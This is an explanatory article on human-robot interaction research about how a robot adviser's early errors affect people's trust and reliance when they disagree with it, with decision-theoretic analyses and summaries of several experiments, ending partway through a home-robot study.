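# First impressions and continued trust in faulty robot advisers when people and robots disagree

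## Robot advisers, disagreements and the meaning of trust

A robot adviser recommends an answer or an action, but a person makes the final decision. For example, someone solving a timed puzzle with a humanoid robot might settle on answer A while the robot says B, and have a few seconds left to submit one or the other. Researchers in human-robot interaction have staged choices like this since the 2010s, mostly in laboratories and often with robots programmed to make mistakes. They study what makes people defer to a robot and how much its errors discourage them from doing so again. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) looked at how people decide when a family healthcare robot contradicts their own memory.

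When a person and a robot both choose answer A and the person submits A, the result does not show whether the person trusted the robot, ignored it or failed to hear it. Only a disagreement trial, in which the person's own answer differs from the robot's advice, shows whom the person followed. Someone who agrees with the robot on eight puzzles out of ten and keeps their own answer on the other two will match its advice 80% of the time without ever following it. Agreement can also make a poor adviser harder to notice, because people tend to look less closely at an AI system's reasoning when they like its conclusion, a finding *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites from earlier work.

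*The Impact of First Impressions on Human-Robot Trust During Problem-Solving Scenarios* (Xu and Howard, 2018) describes an experiment in which 100 participants solved problems under a time limit with advice from a humanoid robot. Whether the robot's initial answer was correct significantly affected whether people took its advice when they disagreed with it. The study also found evidence that people still trusted a malfunctioning robot after seeing it go wrong. A bad start therefore reduces a robot's influence but apparently doesn't eliminate it. How surprising this is depends on what "trust" means, and researchers use the word in several senses.

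### Three accounts of trust

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research and concerns trust between people. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something important to lose. A person who is willing to take a risk already trusts, even before taking it. Predictability is not enough for trust. Employees can predict that a certain boss will always punish the bearer of bad news, and for that reason they do not trust the boss with it. Similarly, a robot that always gives the wrong answer is predictable but does not deserve trust. The definition also assumes that the truster sees the other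 party as acting of its own will, which makes it awkward to apply to robots.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, wrote about autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers, and dropped that condition. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They place this attitude in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. In the puzzle, the person believes that the robot got the last few answers right, comes to regard it as a helpful partner, intends to take its advice, and changes A to B. Mayer and colleagues' willingness is an intention, so it comes one step after Lee and See's attitude. In *Trust Us*, a paper that sets out to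 reconcile the two definitions, a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. Someone might therefore take the robot's advice on a practice puzzle but refuse it when a prize depends on the answer, even though their attitude to the robot hasn't changed.

A third version starts from beliefs. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, wanted a definition that a robot could itself compute with, so they replaced vulnerability with risk and described trust as a belief that the other party will act so as to reduce one's risk, when one has put one's outcomes at risk. They spell out four conditions, which the trust fall (a game in which one player leans back and a partner catches them) makes easy to follow:

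- If the player leans back, the result depends on what the partner does.
- If the player stays upright, the result does not depend on the partner.
- The player prefers being caught to staying upright, and staying upright to being dropped.
- The player thinks it sufficiently probable that the partner will catch them.

The risk of leaning back is the loss from a fall multiplied by the probability of being dropped, and the player compares it with their own aversion to risk. In a puzzle where a wrong answer costs ten points, a person who expects the robot to be wrong one time in five faces a risk of two points by following it. Wagner and colleagues tested the conditions by giving 128 people short stories about investing, hiring and finding an exit. Readers agreed that trust was involved in 93% of responses to stories that met the conditions, but agreed that it was absent in only 66% of responses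 to stories that broke them. Ordinary speakers therefore use the word more broadly than the theory defines it.

A disagreement with a robot doesn't fit the second condition well. A player who declines the trust fall stays standing whatever the partner would have done, but a person who keeps answer A in a two-answer puzzle loses if the robot was right. Rejecting the advice means relying on one's own answer, so every disagreement involves confidence in that answer as well as trust in the robot.

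The three accounts overlap enough to give a working definition of trust for the study of robot advisers. Trust is a person's attitude or belief that the robot will help in a situation where they could lose by depending on it. Reliability is a property of the robot, measured by how often its advice is correct, and a person can trust a robot far more or far less than its reliability warrants.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

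Reliance is the behaviour of using or following the robot's advice, whatever the person believes about it. Compliance is doing what the robot asks or recommends for any reason, including politeness or habit. When a person switches from A to B after the robot says B, the switch counts as both reliance and compliance. It does not by itself show that the person trusts the robot, because trust, reliance and compliance can each occur without the others.

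A person can trust a system without relying on it when something prevents them from acting on that trust. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. In the puzzle, time may run out before the person can enter B.

Wagner and colleagues observed reliance without trust in an experiment that offered people a robot guide through a simulated maze, with a bonus for getting out quickly. After the robot had guided them badly, people tended to report that they had lost trust in it, but many used it again in the next round. Their comments suggested that they thought a poor guide was better than none. People can also choose to have a guide without obeying it.

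Wagner and colleagues cite a study by Bainbridge and colleagues as an example of compliance alone. Participants threw books in the trash because a robot in the room told them to. The robot was not helping them with any decision of their own, so they had no advice to rely on. Some may have trusted it, but politeness or the habit of following instructions in a laboratory would explain their behaviour just as well. Mayer and colleagues had earlier made the same point about people, describing an employee who cooperates with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for doing any harm.

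Researchers do not always distinguish the three. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) observes that "trust" often serves as an umbrella term for any human factors that influence compliance. Saying that people comply because they trust explains very little when the word is used this way.

### Judges, advisers and hidden operators

Psychologists had a method for studying advice long before robots gave any. In a judge–adviser experiment, one person (the judge) answers a question, receives an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. The procedure puts the judge's first opinion on record before the advice can influence it, which is how the experimenter knows that a disagreement exists. When the answers are numbers, researchers calculate a "weight of advice":

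weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a judge estimates the distance between two cities at 100 km, is told 200 km and settles on 130 km, the weight of the advice is 0.3. This is the judge's shift (30 km) divided by the gap between the advice and the first estimate (100 km). People in such experiments typically give advice about this much weight, which is too little if the adviser knows as much as they do. The weight can be calculated only when the advice differs from the first estimate, because otherwise the gap is zero.

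The method is well controlled but leaves out much of how people take advice in everyday life. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and describe the usual laboratory setup. Judges cannot choose whether to receive advice, they and their advisers are strangers with no shared past or future, decisions take minutes, and often the only consequence is a small payment. Taking advice from a household or workplace robot would differ in nearly all these respects.

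Experimenters studying robot advisers need the robot to disagree or err at chosen moments. Many laboratories therefore use the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which an experimenter secretly controls the robot while the participant believes it is acting by itself. *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance* (Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues, 2015) used this method with 56 adults and iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a four-year-old child. The participant said which of two bottles was heavier, which of two sounds was higher or which colour dominated a picture. An operator behind a reflective wall listened and chose the robot's reply, which contradicted the participant whenever the comparison was close. The experimenter then asked whether the participant wished to change their answer. The robot also contradicted the participant on three further questions that had no right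 answer, such as whether a swimming cap or flip-flops matter more at the pool.

In trial runs, people noticed that the robot opposed them even when they were plainly right, and suspected that it was following a strategy. Gaudiello and colleagues therefore had it agree on the obvious comparisons, and afterwards every participant said they had thought it autonomous. But the robot's replies depended on what the participant had said, not on the bottles or the sounds, so participants who changed their answers had no better chance of being right. The experiment can therefore show how readily people yield to a robot, but not whether they yield to one whose advice deserves trust.

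### What each measure records and what it misses

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust itself. Some, such as the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, are backed by evidence that they measure something consistent, while others are sets of questions that researchers wrote for their own study. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review, found that 26.5% of the studies it reviewed used custom questions, 20.6% used validated instruments, and 23.5% combined several kinds of measure. Two experiments that both report "trust" may therefore have used quite different questions.

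Even a good questionnaire has limits. People answer after the event, and *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) warns that such scales can miss moment-to-moment changes, which matter a great deal in studies of how trust changes after an error. One remedy is to ask repeatedly, as *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) did at five points in its experiment. People also report more trust in a robot when nothing is at stake than they would in a situation with real risk, according to *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021). Wagner and colleagues suspect that in some of their experiments people reported trusting the robot because they had just followed it, so the reported trust may not explain why they followed it.

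Another approach is to offer people the robot and see who uses it, as in the maze, or to count how often people override a robot and take over its task. Wagner and colleagues favour all-or-nothing choices partly because people tend to choose the middle of rating scales. But a choice shows trust only if the person saw an alternative, and an observer may wrongly assume that they did.

The most relevant measure here is how often people change their answers to match the robot's. Gaudiello and colleagues divided the number of times a participant did this by the number of disagreements. The average was 0.315 for questions about weights, sounds and colours and 0.199 for questions of social judgement. Most people therefore kept their own answer most of the time, but they gave way more often where they expected a machine to have better senses. The score is an imperfect gauge of trust, because people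 can have other reasons for keeping their answers. One woman who stuck to her judgement of the sounds explained that she was a musician, which suggests confidence in her own hearing more than distrust of the robot.

The opposite error is more common, because a person who was only guessing has little reason to defend the guess. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), a study of planning, found that people used the advice more when they had less confidence in themselves, and also when they had more confidence in the AI. A count of switches doesn't separate these two causes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues used a chatbot as the adviser and corrected for this by asking people, before the conversation began, how confident they were. If *c* is confidence on a scale from 0 to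 1, they put the chance of switching without any persuasion at (1 − *c*)/2, which falls from one half for someone with no idea to zero for someone who is certain. On the decisive question in their first experiment, average confidence was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%. A raw switching rate of 40% would have looked like considerable trust, but it would have been no higher than expected without any persuasion.

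The same experiment shows that people can follow a chatbot's advice much more often than their ratings of it would suggest. Some participants had a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer in four consecutive conversations, and they learned the correct answer after each. In the fifth conversation they still adopted its answer 61% of the time, well above the baseline. Afterwards, they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7. Part of the gap may be because they gave that rating after learning the result of the fifth question too.

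## When a person should follow a robot that disagrees

A person can make a reasonable decision to follow a robot and still be wrong. Researchers often call reliance appropriate when people take correct advice and refuse incorrect advice, but during a disagreement a person doesn't know whether the advice is correct. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a fairer standard, which compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it as well as possible, but is still sometimes wrong. They also measure reliance only in disagreements.

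The simplest version of this standard needs two numbers, the robot's reliability *r* and the person's own accuracy *h*. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that errors are independent, so that the person is no more likely to be wrong when the robot is wrong. In a disagreement exactly one of them is right. The robot alone is right with probability *r*(1 − *h*), and the person alone with probability *h*(1 − *r*). Therefore:

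P(robot right | disagreement) = *r*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *r*)]

If the robot is right 80% of the time and the person 60%, then out of 100 questions, only the robot will be right on about 32 and only the person on about 12. They disagree on these 44 questions, and the robot is right on about 73% of them.

The probability exceeds one half when *r*(1 − *h*) is greater than *h*(1 − *r*). The *rh* terms cancel, leaving *r* > *h*. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person should follow the robot exactly when it is more reliable than they are. For example, someone who is only guessing should follow a robot that is right 55% of the time, while someone who is right 95% of the time should overrule a robot that is right 90% of the time.

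Under this rule, a person who knows *r* and *h*, but cannot judge which questions the robot is more likely to get right, should follow it either in every disagreement or in none. With the 80% robot, the person should always follow. Following it in a random 73% of disagreements, to match its chance of being right, would lower the share of correct answers in those disagreements from 73% to about 60%.

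### When one mistake costs more than the other

Suppose a household robot says that its owner has not taken today's tablet, and the owner remembers taking it. Following the robot wrongly means a double dose, and overriding it wrongly means a missed dose. Let *F* be the loss from following wrongly, *O* the loss from overriding wrongly, and *P* the probability that the robot is right. The expected loss is (1 − *P*)*F* for following and *P* × *O* for overriding, so following is better when:

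*P* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *O*)

If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, as before. If a double dose is nine times as harmful as a missed one, the threshold rises to 90%, so the 73% from the earlier example is too low to justify following the robot. An owner whose memory is right 60% of the time would need a robot that is right more than 93% of the time before following it. If a missed dose is nine times as harmful as a double one, the threshold falls to 10%, and the owner should take the tablet even if the robot is probably wrong, as long as the chance that it is right exceeds 10%. It can therefore be sensible to follow an unreliable robot when ignoring it is risky enough.

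Doctors can use a rule of the same form, treating a patient when the probability of disease exceeds a threshold set by the harm of needless treatment and the benefit of needed treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of testing first, and derives two thresholds between which the doctor should order the test. The robot's owner could likewise count the tablets left in the box. Checking takes effort, however, and *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) treats the effort of reconciling contradictory advice as a drawback of having an AI adviser. That effort brings less benefit the more often people still reject the advice.

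### What one error should change

People rarely know a robot's reliability in advance, so they start with some belief about it and revise that belief as they see the robot's answers. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution is a convenient way to describe this belief, where *a* and *b* work like running counts of correct and incorrect answers. Each correct answer adds one to *a* and each error adds one to *b*, provided that the person learns whether the answer was correct. The expected reliability is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), which can replace *r* in the formula.

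The table compares two people who are each right 60% of the time. One starts with a confident belief that the robot is reliable, Beta(8, 2), perhaps because similar machines have worked well. The other starts with a flat belief, Beta(1, 1), under which every level of reliability is equally likely.

| Starting belief | Answers seen so far | Expected reliability | Chance the robot is right in a disagreement | Better choice at equal stakes |
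|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | None | 80% | 73% | Follow |
| Confident | One error | 73% (8/11) | 64% | Follow |
| Confident | One correct | 82% (9/11) | 75% | Follow |
| Flat | None | 50% | 40% | Keep own answer |
| Flat | One error | 33% (1/3) | 25% | Keep own answer |
| Flat | One correct | 67% (2/3) | 57% | Follow |

The confident person should keep following the robot until it makes four errors in a row, when its expected reliability drops to 57%. For the person with the flat belief, a single answer is enough to decide whether to follow the robot next time. People who reason well could therefore produce both patterns that Xu and Howard reported: a strong effect of the robot's initial answer and continued trust in a robot that has malfunctioned. To call either one a mistake, an experimenter needs to know what participants believed beforehand and whether they had good grounds for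 it.

A steep loss of trust can be reasonable too. Suppose a person thinks there is a 90% chance that a robot is working properly and right 99% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is broken and right only half the time. They expect it to be right 94% of the time. A working robot hardly ever errs, so a single error makes it much more likely that this one is broken, and the expected reliability falls to 57%. This person should then keep their own answer. Their starting expectation was higher than the confident person's, but the same error lowered it far more because they believed that a robot is either working or broken.

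### Whether early errors should count for more

If the robot's reliability *r* is fixed, the order of its correct answers and errors should not affect a person's estimate of it. Any particular sequence with *s* correct answers and *f* errors has probability *r*^*s* × (1 − *r*)^*f*. Someone who starts out considering every reliability equally likely and then sees seven correct answers and three errors ends with Beta(8, 4), an expected reliability of 67%, whether the errors came at the beginning or the end. People depart from this standard when they give early evidence more weight than they would give the same evidence later, which psychologists call a primacy effect.

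A large reaction to the first answer does not by itself show a primacy effect. If a person starts with a flat belief about the robot's reliability, a first error lowers the expected reliability by 17 percentage points, from 50% to 33%. After seven correct answers and three errors, one more error lowers it by only five points, from 67% to 62%. The later error moves the estimate less because the person already has more evidence, but both errors count equally in the final total. A fair test must compare people who have seen the same number of successes and errors in different orders, as some experiments on early and late failures do.

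Even then, order can affect how often people follow the robot during a session. People who see the errors first have good reason to override it in the early rounds, so total reliance may differ between groups who finish with the same belief. Order also matters when people can stop using the robot, because someone who gives up after an early error may never see it succeed. Okamura and Yamada (2020) point out in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* that people may have to change their behaviour to get the new evidence that would lead them to change it.

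A robot's reliability can also change over time, in which case recent answers should count more than old ones. One simple method gives each answer 80% of the weight of the one after it. If two robots each give five correct answers and five wrong ones, counting all answers equally gives both an expected reliability of 50%. With the discount, and a starting belief that every level of reliability is equally likely, the robot whose last five answers were correct has an expected reliability of 67%, and the one whose last five were wrong has 33%. A person who is right 60% of the time should therefore follow the first robot and overrule the second.

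In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, people looked for potholes with a simulated drone and chose at each checkpoint between its automatic inspection and their own examination of the image. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. Okamura and Yamada designed the images so that people would succeed more than 75% of the time on average. The better choice was therefore the automatic inspection in good weather and their own examination in bad weather. A person who knew this could switch as soon as the weather changed, without waiting for errors to accumulate. Lee and See call this sensitivity to changing conditions temporal specificity. Whether a robot's reliability is fixed or changes over time, a person has no reason to give its earliest answers extra weight.

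### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's actual reliability on the task. This is a stricter standard than reasonable belief, because a person with excellent grounds to expect 80% reliability still trusts too much if the robot is right 30% of the time. Lee and See add the idea of resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who rates every robot between 70% and 80% has poor resolution and will be right only about robots in that range. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a causal requirement, under which trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness produces it. Experimenters usually test this by varying the system's trustworthiness and measuring whether people's reliance changes with it.

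Overtrust means trusting a robot more than its reliability and the stakes justify, and undertrust means trusting it less. A person can overtrust a robot by underestimating its chance of error, which makes their value for *P* too high, by underestimating the loss from following it wrongly, which makes their threshold too low, or both. The owner who knows that the robot is right in 73% of disagreements, but doesn't realise that a double dose is nine times as bad as a missed one, overtrusts it. *Overtrust of Robots in High-Risk Scenarios* (Xu, 2018) quotes an earlier definition that similarly covers both people who believe the robot can do something it can't and people who accept too much risk because they expect the system to reduce it.

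A person may undertrust a robot because they expect it to make more errors than it does, exaggerate the harm of following a wrong answer, or overlook the harm of rejecting a right one.

Researchers who need to detect these conditions automatically have used simpler definitions. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for AI systems, subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. A gap larger than a set tolerance counts as overtrust if it is positive and undertrust if it is negative, and the designer can tighten the tolerance where the risk is higher. In Okamura and Yamada's framework, a person overtrusts the system if they think it is better than they are at the task when it is worse, and undertrusts it if they make the opposite error.

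The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose a person thinks a robot is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 80%. Under a strict tolerance, that ten-point gap counts as overtrust. If the person is right 60% of the time, the error does no harm at equal stakes, because they should follow the robot on either figure, and it isn't overtrust under Okamura and Yamada's definition. But a person who is right 85% of the time, and knows it, would follow a robot they should overrule. Comparing the robot with one's own ability is more useful for judging a particular decision, while the gap can indicate trouble if the task or the stakes change.

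People can also misjudge themselves. Someone who is right 60% of the time but thinks they are right 90% of the time will overrule a robot that they correctly believe is right 80% of the time. This looks like undertrust, even though they judged the robot accurately.

### How people err in both directions

The best-known evidence of undertrust comes from studies of statistical forecasts that involved no robot. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Before choosing, some made 15 practice forecasts and saw the model's forecasts and the true results alongside their own. Others saw only the model's results, only their own, or neither.

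The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error in the tasks about students and 90–97% more in a task about airline passengers. Of the people who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This held even among those who had seen it do better, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that made this comparison. People consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, but seeing a person make larger errors mostly did not reduce their confidence in that person.

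Losing some confidence after seeing errors can be reasonable, especially for people who expected near-perfection. Choosing the worse forecaster after seeing both records is much harder to defend, because the choice should depend only on which is better. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that, among people who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants faced a choice closer to a disagreement trial. They judged whether a photograph contained a camouflaged soldier, then saw an automated aid's judgement. The aid was more accurate than they were, but they preferred their own answers.

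*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often favour algorithms before seeing them perform. When participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received a second estimate, they gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told the same number came from other people. In another experiment, which used Dietvorst and colleagues' airline task, 66% of participants chose the algorithm's estimate over their own and 88% chose it over another participant's. The difference suggests that self-confidence explains part of what looks like aversion to machines.

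The two sets of results are compatible, because participants in *Algorithm Aversion* who had not seen the model perform also tended to prefer it or were indifferent. The aversion appeared after participants saw the model err. People might likewise trust a robot adviser a good deal at first and quickly lose that trust.

People can favour an algorithm's advice and still use it too little. The advice about the photograph was off by only one pound, so people should have moved further towards it than they did. In a follow-up test, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm combined the estimates of 314 people. Participants should have adopted its answer completely, a weight of 1, but the average weight they gave it was 0.34. They should have given advice from a single person a weight of 0.5, but gave it 0.24.

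People may give this credit because of a label, even when the algorithm is poor. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work by Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system", and continued to do so after seeing the system err. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes recent evidence that users frequently follow AI advice against their own judgement. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the participants who adopted a chatbot's answer after it had misled them four times clearly showed overtrust, at least in their behaviour.

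### Where the simple model fails

A single reliability figure doesn't show how a robot's accuracy varies between questions. If a robot has good sensors but poor general knowledge, a person might be right to follow it in every disagreement about weights but in none about etiquette. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) therefore argues that people should adjust their trust case by case, using both the AI's and the person's chance of being correct on the question at hand. Telling people only how confident the AI is can mislead them, because an AI with a modest chance of being right may still be more likely to be right than the person.

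Guo and colleagues measured how much these differences matter by reanalysing an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of their losses came from following it on the wrong questions, so teaching them to trust it less would not have helped much. The opposite was true in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker could barely improve on always following it.

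A person and a robot may make the same mistake, such as misreading a blurred label, so their errors are not always independent. With two possible answers and equal stakes, the rule still holds, because *r* > *h* still means that the robot is more often right when they disagree. But shared errors change how often it is right. If the robot is right 80% of the time, the person is right 60% of the time, and both are right 55% of the time instead of the 48% that independence implies, the robot is right in 83% of disagreements, up from 73%. When the stakes are unequal, that increase could be enough to cross the threshold for following the robot. Agreement becomes less reassuring, because the shared answer is right 79% of the time instead of 86%.

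When a question has more than two possible answers, a robot and a person who disagree can both be wrong. Suppose the same robot, which is right 80% of the time, and the same person, who is right 60% of the time, answer a question with four options, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. When they disagree, the robot is right 65% of the time, the person 24%, and neither 11%. The robot's answer is still the better of the two, but the person might do even better by looking for a third answer.

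When answers lie on a scale, a person can also move part of the way toward the robot's answer. Love and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, showed them a machine's estimate, and let them revise their own. The most common strategy was a form of averaging, in which people moved a similar fraction of the distance whether the machine's answer was near or far. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, averaging them can bring the person closer to the truth than following either one.

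Finally, the model assumes that the robot's past answers came from the same kind of task. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions. A wrong turn in a corridor is strong evidence about a robot's navigation but perhaps no evidence about its record of who has taken which tablets. How much an error should count against the robot in other tasks depends on the cause. A failing battery or a corrupted memory could affect everything the robot does, while an outdated map affects only the route. People who see a robot fail usually don't learn the cause, so they can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same mistake.

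## How a robot's first answers affect later reliance on it

*Trust*, Law and Scheutz's 2019 survey of 33 recent papers on trust in robots, describes a 2018 experiment by Xu and Howard in which people counted toothpicks shown briefly on a screen. After the participant reported a count, a humanoid robot, their teammate in a contest against another team, offered its own. The participant could then keep their answer or change it to the robot's. Trials in which the two counts differed were disagreement trials. Few people can count scattered toothpicks exactly at a glance, so participants probably had good reason to want help and little chance of checking it.

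Xu and Howard randomly assigned each of the 100 participants to either a working robot, whose initial answer was correct, or a faulty robot, whose initial answer was incorrect. Law and Scheutz describe the initial answer as obviously right or wrong, which is essential to the design because people can't lose trust over an error they don't notice. Participants worked under a time limit and then answered survey questions about trust.

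People with the working robot accepted its suggestions more often and rated it higher on a survey question about whether they trusted its advice. Reliance and stated trust moved in the same direction, which they don't always do. But Xu and Howard found evidence that people still had some trust in the faulty robot. Similarly, Xu reports that in the pair's pilot study of healthcare the year before, people disclosed personal information to a robot even when it was faulty.

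*How much do you Trust your Self-Driving Car?* (Xu and Howard, 2020) describes two later experiments, one online and one in person, in which an AI agent guided people through driving tasks on a simulated college campus. People again had little time for each decision. A mistake by the agent at the beginning significantly affected their trust, as measured by the survey. The effect of a bad start is therefore not limited to counting tasks or humanoid robots.

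### How a bad start can reduce reliance without ending it

The first finding compares people who saw the robot start well with people who saw it start badly. The second concerns only those who saw it start badly. Both findings would be true if, hypothetically, 60% of those who saw a good start and 40% of those who saw a bad one took the robot's advice.

The rule of following whoever is more reliable could explain why people follow a robot they have just seen miscount, since people guessing the number of toothpicks are not very reliable themselves. For participants who start with a flat belief about the robot, its expected reliability is 67% after one correct answer and 33% after one error. Under this rule, a person who gets half of the counts right should follow the working robot and overrule the faulty one. A person who gets only one in five right should follow even the faulty robot, because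 33% is still better than their own 20%. A person who gets four in five right should overrule both robots.

If participants' abilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, two-thirds of them should follow the working robot and one-third should follow the faulty one. A single bad answer would then halve the robot's influence even if everyone behaved sensibly.

On this account, people who keep following the faulty robot expect it to be wrong two times out of three. A high rate of following after an error may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task more than trust in the robot. The correction for confidence that Jones and colleagues used in their chatbot experiment would also be useful in the toothpick task. Xu and Howard's survey partly addresses this problem, because people could take the robot's advice and still report that they distrusted it, although they may have adjusted their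 ratings to match their choices.

People's behaviour also becomes harder to predict after a robot makes an error. Xu's (2022) dissertation, *Human-Robot Trust in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, covers both the problem-solving and the driving work. Xu reports that a model of who would take a robot's advice performed worse when the robot made mistakes. This may be because people draw different conclusions from the same failure.

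### What would count as a primacy effect

Young children also respond to a robot's first answers. Law and Scheutz describe an experiment by Geiskkovitch and colleagues in which children aged three to five met two robots, one that named a familiar object correctly and one that named a familiar object incorrectly. The robots then held up two different unfamiliar objects and gave both the same name, and the children had to decide which object the name belonged to. They tended to agree with the robot that had been right. The children were using the little evidence they had about each robot, which is not a bias.

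The same may be true of Xu and Howard's participants. Their paper lists "primacy effect" as a keyword, but the experiment cannot separate a primacy effect from ordinary learning, because the two groups never see the same record. Even if both robots gave identical answers from the second question on, the working robot would always have one more correct answer. People who counted all answers equally would trust it more, by the same amount whether the differing answer came first, fifth or last.

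Ordinary learning does predict how the difference between the groups should change. For people who start with a flat belief and then see *n* further answers that are the same in both groups, the expected reliability of the two robots differs by:

gap = 1 ÷ (*n* + 3)

With ordinary learning, the gap between people who saw different first answers is 33 percentage points immediately after the first answer, 17 after three more shared answers and 10 after seven more. *Trust Interplay* (Manor, Parush and Erel, 2025) summarises Xu and Howard's result as a persistent decrease in trust after initial errors. Ordinary learning could produce that persistence, because the gap narrows without closing. If the gap stayed at 33 points through many shared answers, people would probably be giving the first answer extra weight.

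The fairer test from the previous section changes only the order of the answers. Suppose one group sees a robot make three errors and then give seven correct answers, while the other group sees the seven correct answers first. The table shows how reliable a person who starts with a flat belief should expect each robot to be after each answer.

| Answers seen so far | Expected reliability, errors first | Expected reliability, errors last |
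|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Three | 20% | 80% |
| Seven | 56% | 89% |
| Ten | 67% | 67% |

If the people who saw the errors first trust their robot less after the tenth answer, they show a primacy effect. If they trust it more, they are giving recent answers more weight, perhaps because they think the robot has improved.

The two robots can be compared fairly only at the end of the ten rounds. If a person who is right 55% of the time disagrees with the robot on every question, they should follow the robot with the early errors only on the last three questions, but the one with the late errors on every question after the first. An experimenter who added up all ten rounds would find three times as much reliance on the robot with the late errors, and could easily mistake this for a primacy effect.

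People must also be able to recognise the errors. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes an online experiment in which participants reviewed a simulated system's classifications of insect images. Some saw its errors at the beginning and others at the end. The study recruited both novices and people with experience of entomology, because users who are better at detecting errors may change their trust differently. Someone who can't tell one beetle from another won't notice when the system misidentifies them, so early mistakes of this kind won't create a bad first impression. Similarly, a pharmacist might form a poor first impression of a household robot from a mistake about medicines that the robot's owner would never notice.

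### Early and late errors by a home robot

Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *A matter of consequences*, report two experiments on the timing and severity of a home robot's errors. In the first, an online storyboard, 154 participants imagined living with a robot called Jace, which carried out ten household tasks. For one group, Jace made no mistakes. For the other four groups, it got the first three tasks wrong, the next four right and the last three wrong. Serious errors included charging a phone in a toaster and bringing a dishwasher tablet when the user needed paracetamol. Trivial ones included picking the wrong piece of a puzzle and leaving a drink out of reach. Of these four groups, one saw serious errors both times, one saw trivial errors both times, one saw serious errors first and trivial errors last, and one saw the reverse.

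The storyboard ended with a fire in the kitchen. Participants chose whether to leave it to the robot, Jace, deal with it themselves, fight it together with Jace, or get out with Jace and call the fire brigade. Their choices depended significantly on which group they were in. People who had seen no errors were more likely than the rest to leave the fire to Jace. People who had seen serious errors both times were more likely to refuse to trust Jace and less likely to choose to fight the fire together.

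Only two of the groups can be used to judge whether order matters. Both saw three serious errors and three trivial ones, but one group saw the serious errors first and the other saw them last. Rossi and colleagues list the choices that differed significantly from chance, and neither group's choices are on the list. With an average of about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It gives no support to the idea that early errors do more damage than later ones, but it is good evidence that serious errors do more damage than no errors.

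Participants who did not trust Jace mostly gave its errors as the reason. Some of those who trusted it said they forgave the errors because it had done better afterwards. People who scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness were more inclined to trust it, while age, gender and country made no detectable difference. All the participants were only imagining the danger, although 69% rated the scenarios as realistic. Real consequences can change behaviour. Law and Scheutz cite a driving simulator experiment by Pedersen and colleagues, in which people who believed that a crash would give them an electric shock took control from the car more often.

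*Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, by Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, describes the second experiment, which used a real robot and did separate early errors from late ones. Twice a week for three weeks, six people visited a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. There, Care-O-bot 4, a humanoid robot 1.58 metres tall and weighing 140 kg, offered them games, helped with a shopping list, booked a restaurant and served drinks.

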